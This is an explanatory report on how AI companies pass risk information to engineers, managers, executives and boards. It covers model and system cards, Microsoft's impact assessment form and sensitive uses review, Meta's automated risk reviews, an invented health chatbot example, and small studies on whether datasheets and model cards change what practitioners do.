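# Reporting AI risks inside the companies that build AI: managers, boards and employees as readers

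## Who inside an AI company needs to know about its risks?

Internal reporting means passing information about an AI system's risks and effects to people within the organisation that builds or runs it. This information can range from a failed test that an engineer notes in a shared file to a long assessment of whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The people who find a problem are often not the people who can decide what to do about it. For example, a tester who sees a chatbot give bad advice usually cannot postpone its release, while the chief executive who could postpone it has probably never read the conversation.

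Internal risk reporting matters for ordinary AI products, where the usual worries are wrong answers, unfair treatment of some users and leaks of personal data. It also matters for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence prepared for governments, found that these companies' safety policies mostly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. Some of these risks arise during internal deployment, when the developer's staff and systems use a model before any customer has seen it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, 2026) divides the dangers of that period into misbehaviour by the AI and misuse by insiders, and notes that outsiders can see little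 of either.

In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed methods of documenting AI systems and 22 papers with evidence on their use. They distinguish documentation, which is what a company records, from transparency, which concerns who gets to read it. A complete file may never reach the people with an interest in it, and a published summary may leave out the details that matter most. This gap can occur just as easily inside a company, though writers on AI usually have the public in mind when they describe it. For example, one team may keep a careful test log that the legal department does not know exists.

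Some of this information is impossible to recover by inspecting the finished system. Examples from Winecoff and Bogen include how people labelled the training data, which legal or ethical reviews took place and which remedies the developers applied. If nobody recorded this at the time, later readers depend on what colleagues remember.

### The documents

A model card describes how developers built and tested a model and what its limits are. A system card does the same for a whole AI system, including the filters, tools and interface around the model. Bengio and colleagues say that developers commonly publish pre-release test results in one or the other.

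An impact assessment is a structured form in which a team states a system's intended use, the people affected, possible harms and planned remedies. It often covers one particular use of the technology. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) defines such a use by its purpose, the organisation that deploys the system, the people subject to it, the technical capability and the sector. Face-matching software would therefore need separate assessments for unlocking a phone and for checking travellers at a border.

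In a risk report, a developer assesses its models' risks and explains why it continues to build or run them. The capitalized term "Risk Report" refers to those written by Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones, and publishes system cards with individual releases. Instead of a fixed schedule, Maheshwari proposes that a developer write a risk report whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model enters internal use.

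A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Unlike a card, it has a conclusion, so readers can challenge the reasoning behind it as well as check the facts. An incident report records a failure or harm that the development or use of an AI system has caused.

Most published work on these documents assumes readers other than the company's own managers. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies together with universities and civil society groups, issued a draft on corporate disclosure, *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026). Its table matches eight kinds of report to six audiences: investors, regulators, insurers, safety researchers, business customers and developers, and a mixed group that includes civil society and labour. The table has no column for managers or directors. That is natural in a guide to public reporting,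 but guidance with a wider remit has a similar gap. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends reporting risk factors to "internal and external stakeholders", but its examples are downstream developers and regulators. According to *Impact Assessment Card*, most of the documents that do serve people inside a company help technical staff communicate with one another. Executives and directors are therefore likely to be reading documents written for other people.

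### The readers and what they can decide

Partnership on AI borrows a test from financial reporting for deciding what belongs in a report. Information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the reader's decisions. The test was made for investors, but it also works inside a company. Applying it requires first working out what each reader can decide.

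Engineers and data scientists can change the training data, filters, model and tests. To fix a failure, they need to know the exact input and output, the model version, and whether it happens again under the same conditions. A percentage alone is of little use to them because it doesn't show what to fix.

Product managers decide what the product is for, who can use it and what to tell users on screen about its limits. They need to know which users and uses a problem affects, and whether a narrower product would avoid it. Governance and legal staff can demand a review, or object that a planned use would break the law or company policy, so they need to know the intended use, where the data came from, who is affected and what remedies are already in place. Winecoff and Bogen note that compliance teams cannot change the product's code and data scientists do not conduct legal reviews, so a document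 helps most when it directs readers to steps they have the authority to take.

Executives divide up money and staff, and decide whether to release, delay, change or withhold a system. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer have the final word on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Executives need to know how large a risk is, how uncertain that estimate is, what it would take to reduce the risk, how much would remain afterwards, and whether experts disagree. Board directors supervise the executives and rarely choose between technical remedies, but they can question a plan, ask for an independent check or replace the management. To do this, they need to know which risks management has accepted and how far they can trust its account.

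Most employees have no vote on a launch, but at a frontier developer many of them use unreleased models in their daily work and may be the first to see one behave oddly. They need to know what to look out for and where to report concerns. They also have an interest in whether their employer's public statements are true. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists assurance to insiders, such as board members and safety teams, as one benefit of telling the public more about internal models.

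Some evidence suggests that the information people want depends more on the decision they face than on their job title. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 400 people, including 94 "builders", who were either technical developers or members of product teams. Of the builders, 73% knew or had used system cards, against 29% of ordinary users. The builders chose the three kinds of information they would find most useful in each of two situations. The share who chose the limits on what a system should be used for was 15% in a low-stakes task of judging a chatbot's answer, and 38% when choosing between AI models for a product. The share who picked at least one item about governance, such as independent audits or information on training data, rose from 56% to 77%. Policymakers also received a scenario from their own field, but it still asked them to judge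 a chatbot's answer, and their priorities barely changed. The survey puts engineers and product staff in one group and has no group for executives or directors, so it cannot show what executives or directors would have chosen.

Some companies have rules that base who must approve a model on its level of risk. NVIDIA, the chip maker, rates the risk of its models on a five-level scale, as Bengio and colleagues describe. At the two lowest levels, the engineering team documents its test results, and at the third it also documents its remedies, for periodic review. A model at the fourth level needs a detailed risk assessment and approval from the leader of the business unit, while one at the fifth needs approval from an independent committee. However, a rule about who approves a model does not determine who else is told about its risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)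 gave NVIDIA's policy 10% for how it arranges to report risk to senior management and the board, because it found little more than a brief mention of keeping the "correct stakeholders" informed.

### Producers, consumers and four routes to better governance

Winecoff and Bogen sort the people around a document into producers, who write it, and consumers, who read and use it. One person can be both. A compliance officer, for example, may read the engineers' account of a system and then write down for them the limits on how they may use it. The distinction is useful because the two groups want different things. A producer spends hours writing a document, often close to a deadline, while much of the benefit goes to a consumer in another department. Producers also tend to record what their own team finds relevant. In one project on documenting healthcare data, the machine-learning experts cared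 most about the composition of the dataset, while the healthcare experts cared most about the diagnoses and how the data had been collected. If either group had written the documentation alone, it might have left out what the other needed.

A company could write a separate version of a risk report for each kind of reader. Winecoff and Bogen see advantages in this, since technical reports of more than 50 pages are of little help to people without technical training. But separate versions take longer to write and update, and readers may not know which one is authoritative.

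One paper draws on the literature to identify four ways documentation could improve governance. It notes that direct evidence of such improvement is limited, so the four are best read as hypotheses.

The most familiar reason to document a dataset or model is to inform later users. A team that takes one over learns from the document what its makers intended it for and what they assumed. The team may discover that the training data came from a different population than the one it plans to serve, or that the makers collected the data without consent, in which case company policy may forbid using it. Without the document, the team might find this out only after training a model.

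A document can also support work across teams, since no single group sees the whole of development. Even an incomplete one can give a designer enough background to ask a data scientist sensible questions, and much of the value then comes from their conversation.

Documentation could also prompt producers and consumers to think through ethical questions. Many templates include questions about known biases, safety concerns or harm to marginalised groups, and the person filling them in has to at least consider these issues. Someone who reads the answers may reconsider whether to use the system at all.

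Finally, internal reporting can improve development practice generally. Engineers who must justify a choice in writing may choose more carefully. Written records of failed attempts keep the next team from repeating them, and documentation helps newcomers learn the system faster and gives auditors material to examine. Writing also improves safety if it reveals a problem before release, because fixes to a running service tend to be rushed and incomplete.

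### An invented example

Suppose that a company is about to launch a chatbot for health questions. Its testers hold 200 conversations with it, and in 3 of them the chatbot gives dangerous advice. The company, the chatbot and the figures are all invented. An engineer receives this report:

> The current build gave dangerous advice in 3 of 200 test conversations (1.5%, 95% interval 0.3% to 4.3%). Two cases concerned paracetamol taken with a cold remedy that also contains it. In the third, the chatbot told a user with chest pain to wait until morning. Our staff wrote all the test questions. The transcripts are attached.

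The interval is the range of true failure rates that fit reasonably well with what the testers saw. It is wide because 200 conversations is a small sample. With 30 failures in 2,000 conversations, the rate would still be 1.5%, but the interval would shrink to about 1.0% to 2.1%. Even no failures in 200 conversations would have been compatible with a true rate of up to 1.8%. The interval accounts only for random variation in the sample, so the true rate could lie outside it if real patients ask vaguer or stranger questions than the staff did.

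The product manager receives a summary:

> Testing found dangerous advice in 1.5% of conversations, mostly about drug doses. Engineering can add a dosage filter before launch.

This version adds a remedy, which a product manager needs, but leaves out the interval, the size of the test and where the questions came from, so 1.5% now looks like a settled fact. Because it says "mostly", readers won't learn about the chest pain, which a dosage filter would not catch.

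The executive sees one line in a launch review:

> Safety testing: 98.5% pass rate. Fix for medication advice in progress. On track for launch.

This is all accurate, but the failure rate has become a pass rate, the wording no longer mentions the danger, and nobody has multiplied the failure rate by the number of users. If people hold a million such conversations a day, a failure rate of 1.5% means about 15,000 cases of dangerous advice daily, with a range of roughly 3,000 to 43,000. The executive decides whether to launch, but none of the versions includes this number, which bears most directly on that decision.

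The board paper reads:

> The health assistant has completed safety testing. Management is addressing the issues identified, and the launch remains on schedule.

A director cannot tell from this whether the issues were spelling mistakes or deaths. Each person in the chain read one version and wrote the next without lying, but cut what seemed to be detail. The directors end up relying on a text whose writer may never have seen a transcript.

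Some cutting is right, since a director has no use for the transcripts. By the test of materiality, what has to survive is whatever could change the reader's decision, and in this case it fits into a few lines:

> In tests, the health assistant gave dangerous advice in about 1.5% of conversations. At expected traffic, that is about 15,000 conversations a day, though the true figure could be between 3,000 and 43,000. Management proposes to launch with a fix that addresses two of the three failures found.

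A director who reads this can ask why the launch should not wait for the third.

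## What do product teams write down about risks, and who reviews it?

Microsoft requires product teams to write down the risks of an AI system before they start building it. The team completes an impact assessment, sends it to named reviewers and waits for their approval. It must revise the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release. Microsoft (2022) set out these duties in the second version of its *Responsible AI Standard*, its internal rulebook for AI products. Microsoft has also published the blank form, a guide to filling it in and yearly figures on its reviews.

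### Where the forms came from

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card. They wanted developers to report a model's performance separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor results for one group. Developers write the card after building the model, and nobody has to approve it.

In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed a fuller procedure in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Auditors who work for the company, but not on the team building the system, examine it before launch. They work through five stages and collect or write documents at each.

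| Stage | What the auditors do | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Compare the planned use with the company's principles | Ethical review of the use, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who is building the system and whom it affects | Stakeholder map, interview records, first analysis of possible failures |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development team's own records | Audit checklist, model cards, datasheets on the training data |
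| Testing | Try to make the system fail, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity | Results of adversarial tests, risk chart |
| Reflection | Agree on remedies with the product team | Remediation plan, design history file, summary report |

The company then decides whether to launch. Other methods multiplied in the same period, and *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) reports 38 distinct impact assessment methods by 2021.

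### Microsoft's form

The template Microsoft (2022) released has five parts. In the first, the team names the system, the authors and the reviewers, gives the planned release dates, and explains in plain language what it is building and why. The team also lists the places and languages the system will serve and each intended use, stating who will use the system, for what purpose and where. In its guide to the template, Microsoft (2022) advises teams to write for a reader who understands the basics of AI but knows nothing about the system.

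The team fills in the second part once for every intended use. The team explains why the system would solve the user's problem and lists the people it could affect, with possible benefits and harms for each. The team also names whoever will oversee the system after release and any demographic groups for whom it might work less well. Four multiple-choice questions cover how well proven the technology is, how complex the task is, how unpredictable the setting is and what role people will play. Answers to the last question range from the system doing nothing until a person approves to people only dealing with error alerts.

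The third part covers what could go wrong. The team notes any use that the law or company policy restricts, any use it did not design or test the system for, and the system's known limitations. It also describes predictable failures, including false alarms and misses, and ways someone could misuse the system. Three yes-or-no questions then determine whether the project needs a special review. The fourth part covers data. In the fifth, the team gathers all the harms in one table, with a first idea for remedying each, and marks which of the Standard's 17 goals apply.

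Microsoft's guide gives the example of a fictional hospital system that predicts how long patients will stay, so that staff can allocate beds. The team notices that patients on low incomes may have had short stays because they could not afford longer ones. A system trained on records of those stays would predict short stays for similar patients and might leave them without a bed. The proposed remedy is to compare how well the system performs for this group and for others, and to redesign it if there is a gap. An engineer looking only at overall accuracy could easily miss the problem, since the predictions might match the historical records well.

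The form ends with a table for signatures. At a minimum, the product manager checks that the assessment is complete, and the team must get any other approvals its part of the company requires. Each reviewer enters a name, role, date and comments, and confirms a printed statement that people with different expertise worked on the document. The statement doesn't cover whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a reviewer who considers it too high has to write that in the comments or withhold approval.

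Later in development, the team sets release criteria, the test results the system should achieve. For some of the Standard's goals, including human oversight, a team that misses a criterion must agree with the reviewers on a written plan for managing the shortfall until the team can fix it. The rule does not explicitly require the team to delay the release.

Others have used Microsoft's template, as in *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT*, which became public under New Zealand's Official Information Act. Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the new version has separate chapters for AI that the company develops and outside applications that it only deploys, and adds requirements for particular situations, such as systems that act on a user's behalf. The 2022 form is therefore a guide to the kind of information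 Microsoft collects, but its current forms may differ.

### The sensitive uses review

The three yes-or-no questions are whether use or misuse of the system could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to credit, work or healthcare; cause significant physical or psychological injury; or restrict anyone's human rights. If any answer is yes, the team must report the project to the Office of Responsible AI, the central unit that runs the review.

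The reviewers come from outside the product team. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists engineers, lawyers, social scientists and cybersecurity specialists among them, and a wider panel adds experts in fields such as human rights and privacy. The reviewers advise the product team during development, and the review ends with requirements that often go beyond the general rules.

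One such case was Smart Impression, which drafts the summary of a radiologist's report. The main worry was that a draft might mention something the radiologist had not found, or leave out where in the body a finding was. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and blocked drafts from being filed in a patient's record until a radiologist approved them. In a private preview, more than 100 radiologists used the tool on 40,000 reports. By the end of the later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged. This suggests that the drafts are useful, but it is weaker evidence that they are safe, because a radiologist in a hurry may also accept a draft with a mistake in it. Microsoft says its reviews of health products often look for ways to reduce such over-reliance.

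The sensitive uses team has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. Over 450 of them, nearly a quarter, came between July 2025 and June 2026, or about nine a week. More than 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents or similar systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Nearly 30% were projects built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences. In the same twelve months, almost 2,500 generative AI products and features went through a broader pre-release review.

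Microsoft mostly describes outcomes for individual products. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and change calendars, went through a sensitive uses review and reached general release in June 2026. It must ask the user before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions already gave permission. Smart Impression also went on sale. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, an account of the same programme, mentions the company's claim to have declined to build and deploy certain applications, so a review can apparently end in refusal too. The case counts show how much work the reviewers do, but judging how strict they are would require knowing how many projects they refused, delayed or substantially changed.

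After the European Union banned practices such as social scoring, Microsoft added them to its list of restricted uses so that teams would not design or deploy systems for them. Its most capable models fall under a separate framework. In what appears to be its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a reporting scheme for AI developers, Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

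### The form for the invented health chatbot

The company with the health chatbot could have used the same form. The example below shows how its team might complete the main fields before development and where a reviewer could step in. All the entries are invented.

| Field | What the team writes | What a reviewer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Adults at home ask about symptoms and common medicines | Change: limit the first release to general information, without doses |
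| Fitness for purpose | Web searches give people conflicting advice; we expect the chatbot to be clearer | Stop: ask for evidence before development begins |
| People affected, and harms | Users may take too much medicine or delay seeking care | Change: add children, whose parents will ask on their behalf |
| Role of people | Staff respond to error alerts but do not see answers before users do | Change: require a handover to a nurse for urgent symptoms |
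| Unsupported uses | Emergencies; advice on prescription drugs | Change: ask how the chatbot will recognise an emergency |
| Predictable failures | Miss: it tells someone with a heart attack to wait. False alarm: it sends a healthy person to hospital | Change: set a separate release criterion for each |
| Sensitive use | Yes, risk of physical injury | Stop: hold the project until the central reviewers have set their requirements |
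| Remedies | Dosage filter; fixed emergency message for chest pain | Change: require a test of each remedy |
| Sign-off | Product manager, company doctor, lawyer | Stop: withhold approval |

Suppose the reviewers accept a criterion of at most one dangerous answer in 1,000 conversations. The original 200 test conversations were too few to show that the chatbot met it. The testers would need about 3,700 conversations with no dangerous answers to bring the upper end of the confidence interval down to 0.1%. At a million conversations a day, 0.1% would still mean 1,000 dangerous answers daily, so a reviewer might well object to the criterion itself.

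The team has to update the form before release, and the form should now include the three failures. The table lists a separate remedy for chest pain, so a reader can still see the problem that the earlier summaries left out. But the form only helps if somebody rereads it. An executive who sees "impact assessment: approved" on a slide knows no more than before. Length may be part of the problem. In a study with 235 people, *Impact Assessment Card* found that participants wrote better emails for or against a proposed system, and wrote them faster, with a short card than with a full assessment report.

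Microsoft's Copilot Health answers health questions and can draw on a user's medical records and wearable data. In its sensitive uses review of the product, Microsoft identified two main risks, which were answers not based on credible sources and answers given without enough information about the user. For example, someone who asks about calf pain may not mention a recent long flight, which could point to a blood clot. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions and to show material from Harvard Health on more than 500 common conditions and treatments. Over 250 clinicians evaluated it, as did members of the public, before Microsoft released it to selected adults in the United States in May 2026. Microsoft's public account describes these tests but does not give a rate of dangerous answers.

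### What the international standard recommends

ISO/IEC 42005, which two international standards bodies published in May 2025, gives general guidance on impact assessments for AI systems. It advises an organisation to document its procedure, decide when to carry out or repeat an assessment, and assign responsibility for each task. The assessment should cover the system and its intended uses, the data and model, the people affected, benefits and harms, failures, foreseeable misuse, and remedies. Microsoft's form has a field for nearly all of these topics.

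ISO/IEC 42005 treats analysing, reporting and approving the results of an assessment as separate steps, so an organisation has to decide who receives the assessment as well as who signs it. It also recommends setting thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses in advance. Serious cases can then go to senior people even when the product team would prefer to keep them.

All of this is voluntary. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, does contain requirements, including one to assess the effects of AI systems, and companies can seek certification under it. Microsoft obtained certification for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software, in early 2025. The certificate covers how a company manages AI, so it does not show that reviewers reached the right conclusion about a particular risk.

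### Should software do the reviewing?

Microsoft had 2,500 generative AI products and features to review in a year, and has automated part of the sorting. Employees answer a few factual questions about a planned launch, and software assigns requirements based on the launch's level of risk. Microsoft says this helps non-expert staff, and that it has added quality checks on the results. Projects that meet the sensitive use criteria still go to human reviewers.

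In May 2025 the American public radio network NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers had carried out almost all of them. Under the new procedure, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases instantly receive a decision listing the risks and the requirements it had to meet. Before launch, the team itself would confirm that it had met those requirements. Human review would no longer be the default, but a person would still review projects that raised new risks or that the team wanted to discuss.

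Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human expertise for new and complex issues. But according to the documents NPR had seen, Meta was also considering automation in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people, where it is hard to call every decision low-risk. In October 2025 the New York Times and Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk review organisation as automated checks replaced manual work. The plan seems to have gone ahead, although it is unclear from the job cuts whether automation reached 90%.

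Companies have good reasons to automate some reviews. Many launches are small changes to existing products, and a team that waits three weeks for someone to approve a new button learns to see the review as an obstacle. Software also gives the same answer to the same facts, whereas one human reviewer may demand a filter that another would not have thought of. Reviewers can spend the time saved on routine cases on difficult ones. Human approval doesn't guarantee much scrutiny either, since a reviewer with fifty forms to clear in a week will skim some of them.

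The main objection is that the software relies on the product team's answers. The team behind the health chatbot might sincerely describe it as "general wellness information", and the software may then assign it the same requirements as a recipe app. A doctor reading the same form might ask what happens when a user mentions chest pain. Such questions are the main reason to have a reviewer from outside the team, and a questionnaire can include only those that somebody thought of in advance. Product managers also have a reason to answer optimistically, because their employers usually judge them on what they launch.

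Meta's assurance that it automates only low-risk decisions does not fully answer this objection, because a person or a program must first decide which projects are low-risk. If software decides this from the team's own answers, a dangerous project that sounds harmless in those answers may never reach a human reviewer. Microsoft's sorting has the same weakness to the extent that it relies on the team to recognise a sensitive use.

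A company could measure the problem by having people recheck a random sample of the automated decisions. The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose that software handles 2,250 of 2,500 reviews in a year, and people recheck 100 of its decisions and find no mistakes. The true error rate could still be as high as 3.6%, or about 80 projects a year. With 500 clean rechecks, the upper limit would fall to about 0.7%, or about 17 projects. The people rechecking would also need to talk to the product teams, because if they read only the questionnaires, they would miss the same risks as the software.

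## Does writing or reading these documents change how practitioners act?

A product team can complete every field of an impact assessment and then release the system exactly as planned. The document makes a difference only if someone notices a risk while writing or reading it, decides to act on it, and gets the product changed. This process can fail at any step. For example, a doctor on the health chatbot team might notice the bad advice about chest pain and propose a handover to a nurse, but the product manager might still leave the handover out because it would delay the launch.

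Researchers know most about whether people notice risks and least about whether products change. Winecoff and Bogen's review lists eleven studies of practitioners in research settings and seven of their real work. Most of the evidence comes from a single point in time, so it cannot show whether a team behaves differently after a year of filling in these documents.

### Engineers who read a datasheet

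A datasheet answers standard questions about a dataset, such as where the data came from, who appears in it and which uses are unsuitable. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether reading a datasheet helps engineers notice ethical problems. The experiment appeared as a journal article in 2021.

Boyd recruited 23 people who built machine-learning systems or worked with training data. They had 3.5 years of experience on average, and eight were students. Each spent about 25 minutes planning an invented project and thinking aloud, while Boyd recorded their voice and screen. In the project, a national chain of jewellery shops wanted software that would detect faces on its security cameras, and later recognise repeat offenders and flag suspicious behaviour. Everyone received a description of the project and 171 sample photographs. Boyd classified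 71% of the photographs as showing men and 89% as showing white people. Boyd deliberately chose this imbalance because a system trained on such photographs may make more mistakes with women and people who are not white.

Eleven of the 23 participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. It mentioned that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white, and that the people in them had not necessarily agreed to publication. It did not mention the other problems Boyd had planted, such as risks to shoppers' privacy. After the planning session, Boyd interviewed each participant, starting with general questions about the plan and ending with a direct one about ethical or legal issues.

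Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical issue before the interview, compared with four of the 12 without. By the end of the interview, everyone had named at least one issue except one person who had a datasheet but had never read it. Most of the engineers could therefore see a problem, but many did not mention it until somebody asked. Boyd suggests that the datasheet may have worked partly by signalling that ethics was part of the task. If so, a manager could get some of the same benefit by asking about ethical issues in a meeting.

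The experiment was small. If the datasheet had no effect, random assignment alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 22% of the time. An experiment would need more than 40 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the usual 5% significance threshold.

The participants may have noticed issues themselves or just repeated what they had read. Boyd counted six times when the datasheet prompted someone to recognise an issue, and three of these came during passages on technical matters, such as how the photographs had been selected. One engineer joked through most of the document until reaching the statement that nobody had analysed the project's effects on the people in the photographs, then said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable".

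Winecoff and Bogen write that both groups in the experiment struggled to turn their concerns into concrete plans. Boyd is more cautious and reports that the groups could not be compared because too few participants decided what to do without being prompted. In the interviews, most people had ideas for correcting the skewed photographs, but they disagreed about the goal. Four wanted the photographs to match the shops' customers, four wanted equal numbers from every group, and one wanted them to match the population of criminals. Two considered darkening pictures of light-skinned people, but one dropped the idea after realising that facial features also differ. Many participants worried about privacy, but only two considered doing anything about it.

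One hint that the datasheet affected decisions is that all four participants who suggested replacing the photographs with a different dataset had received it. But two engineers who had the datasheet still weighed errors differently. One wanted to know how badly a false match could harm a person before deciding whether to use a model at all. The other preferred false alarms to missed thieves because a missed thief would cost the shop more.

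### What writers leave out

Someone who writes a document has to think of the risks and then choose which ones to record. Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues (2024), in *Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models*, studied that choice with eight participants. Each imagined developing a system to support decisions on either loans or university admissions, and filled in a model card for it while talking to a researcher. The researchers then compared the conversations with the cards. The participants seem to have recorded only some of the ethical issues they had thought about. The team first published this result in 2022 in *Using model cards for ethical reflection*.

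This study shows why a reader should be careful with a short list of concerns, since the writer may have thought of others. It involved only eight people and invented systems, so it cannot show how often developers leave things out. The participants were also reluctant to let their systems decide alone, and tended to rely on somebody outside the design team to act as an intermediary between the system and the people affected. In a real company, someone would have to check that this person exists and has time for the role.

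For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 people on four teams at one large technology company, then gave them a 15-page form with the 51 questions from the standard datasheet. Most participants filled it in for a dataset they had recently used, and the researchers interviewed everyone again. The form asked about consent, the demographic groups in the data and tasks the dataset should not be used for, but participants did not connect the questions with responsible AI. They cared more about whether the company had approved a dataset for use than about whether they should use it and what might go wrong.

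They did see practical benefits, such as finding datasets and helping new colleagues. One team had already written its own short form for recording where data came from, after someone developed a model with a dataset of undocumented origin. A team member said the data was very useful in itself but useless without that record. The form changed the team's practice, but it followed a serious mistake, and no official form had required it.

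Heger and colleagues stress that their study was not a test of datasheets themselves. They gave participants all the questions at once, in a separate document, without the usual guidance on when to answer each one, and they had no comparison group. Even so, the results differ sharply from Boyd's, for several possible reasons. Boyd's participants read about unfamiliar data in a project with planted problems, while Heger's wrote about data from their ordinary work, which they presumably considered good enough to use. A completed datasheet also contains answers, and reading "nobody has analysed the effects" is more alarming than seeing an empty box. If familiarity is the main reason, a company would gain more from having an outsider read the form than from asking the people who fill it in to try harder.

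### A shorter document for people who have to advise

*Impact Assessment Card*, a 2025 study by Edyta Bogucka and colleagues, examined a later stage, when someone reads an assessment and recommends for or against a system. The 235 participants were AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public chosen to match the US population by age, sex and race. The card lists the system's purpose, its risk level under EU law, its benefits, risks, remedies and technical details, contact points for reporting problems, and any certifications. The researchers had designed it with help from 12 people in three focus groups.

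Participants wrote emails for or against a proposed system, modeled on the advice a compliance expert might give an ethics committee. In all three groups, the card led to faster and better work than the full report, and participants preferred it. Members of the public liked it most.

Because every participant had some document, the study supports making assessments shorter but cannot show how much better any assessment is than none. The researchers also measured the quality of a recommendation that had no consequences, whereas in practice a well-written email may recommend a harmful system, or a committee may ignore excellent advice.

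Shorter documents can have drawbacks too. In an earlier study that Bogucka and colleagues cite, non-experts found short model cards easier to understand than long ones but trusted the AI slightly less. Lower trust could be good or bad, depending on how much trust the system deserves. In a more serious example from Winecoff and Bogen, a hospital dataset contains a time for each entry, and a summary might reasonably leave out how staff recorded those times. A team sorting patients into broad categories would hardly need this information, but a team predicting how patients' health changes over a year could build a faulty model without it.

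### Practitioners who saw the problem

*Documenting computer vision datasets* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on fieldwork at two data collection companies and interviews with 30 experts who requested or used such data, according to Nunes and colleagues. Some practitioners who reflected on how they labelled images of people recognised that identities such as race are complicated. Winecoff and Bogen report that the organisation still defined race by a fixed set of categories and allowed only one per person. Business demands largely determined what it documented and how, regardless of what its staff or the people in the data believed.

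Better questions on a form would not have helped much here, because the staff had already noticed the problem but lacked the power to change the categories. Miceli and colleagues want documentation to also cover this inequality, including the relationship between the clients who commission a dataset and the workers who label it. Later users would then know who had made the decisions, but documentation alone would not give the workers any say in them. A client might also refuse to pay for the extra work.

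Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) studied practitioners at work and found a similar difficulty. People who recognise and record an ethical concern may have little influence over their organisation's goals, products and deadlines. Shen and colleagues (2022) had a more hopeful result. They worked with Wikipedia communities on a method in which the people concerned discuss their values and a system's trade-offs as they document it. According to Winecoff and Bogen's summary, this led to more informed decisions about design and deployment. But Wikipedia's volunteers help run the site, and few employees of a technology company have that kind of say over its products.

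The table shows how far each group of researchers followed the path from a noticed risk to a changed product.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers examined | Furthest step covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd | 23 engineers and others who work with training data | Ethical issues and remedies that people mentioned | Intending to act, in an exercise |
| Nunes and colleagues | 8 developers of invented systems | Issues they discussed and issues they recorded | Noticing and recording, in an exercise |
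| Heger and colleagues | 14 employees of one company | Answers to a form, and views on documentation | Noticing, with real datasets |
| *Impact Assessment Card* | 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public | Speed and quality of a recommendation | Intending to act, in an exercise |
| Miceli and colleagues | 2 companies and 30 experts | Documentation practices and who controls them | Outcome at work: the categories stayed |
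| Shen and colleagues | Wikipedia communities | Decisions about design and deployment | Deciding, with those affected taking part |

None of these studies compared real products made with and without a document. A company that reviews thousands of launches a year could make this comparison by giving a new form to randomly chosen teams, then counting how many teams with and without it changed, delayed or abandoned a release. The count would include pointless changes, so independent testers would also have to check whether the released systems caused fewer failures.

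### Four barriers

In their review, Winecoff and Bogen sort the obstacles practitioners face into weak incentives, poor communication between teams, limits on ethical action and poor fit with daily work. The review is limited because they chose studies for relevance, without setting selection rules in advance, and did not observe any company themselves. Still, several independent research teams reported similar complaints.

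Incentives come up most often. Chang and Custis (2022), Heger's team and Miceli's team all found that organisations tend to neglect documentation unless a regulation or a client demands it. Employees also expect product work to count for more than documentation in their evaluations and promotions. In early trials of one detailed method, practitioners needed two to three hours per dataset, plus the time to gather the information. For a company with 1,000 datasets, that is 2,000 to 3,000 hours, or more than a year of one person's work.

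Under pressure, people copy text from an old document about a different system, skip questions they can't answer, or try to remember months later why they made a decision. They also skip even basic steps. In a survey of data scientists that Heger and colleagues cite, about 60% expected others to reuse their datasets, yet between a quarter and a third did not label the columns. Fewer than 30% of published model cards include evaluation results. A poor document can be worse than none, because a later team may rely on it and not investigate further.

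Fear of breaking a rule is also an incentive, and practitioners respond to it more than to ethical arguments. This fear helps a company enforce its existing rules, but it does little to address new kinds of harm, because an employee who has checked the list of approved datasets may believe the ethical work is done. The behaviour Heger and colleagues observed fits this explanation well.

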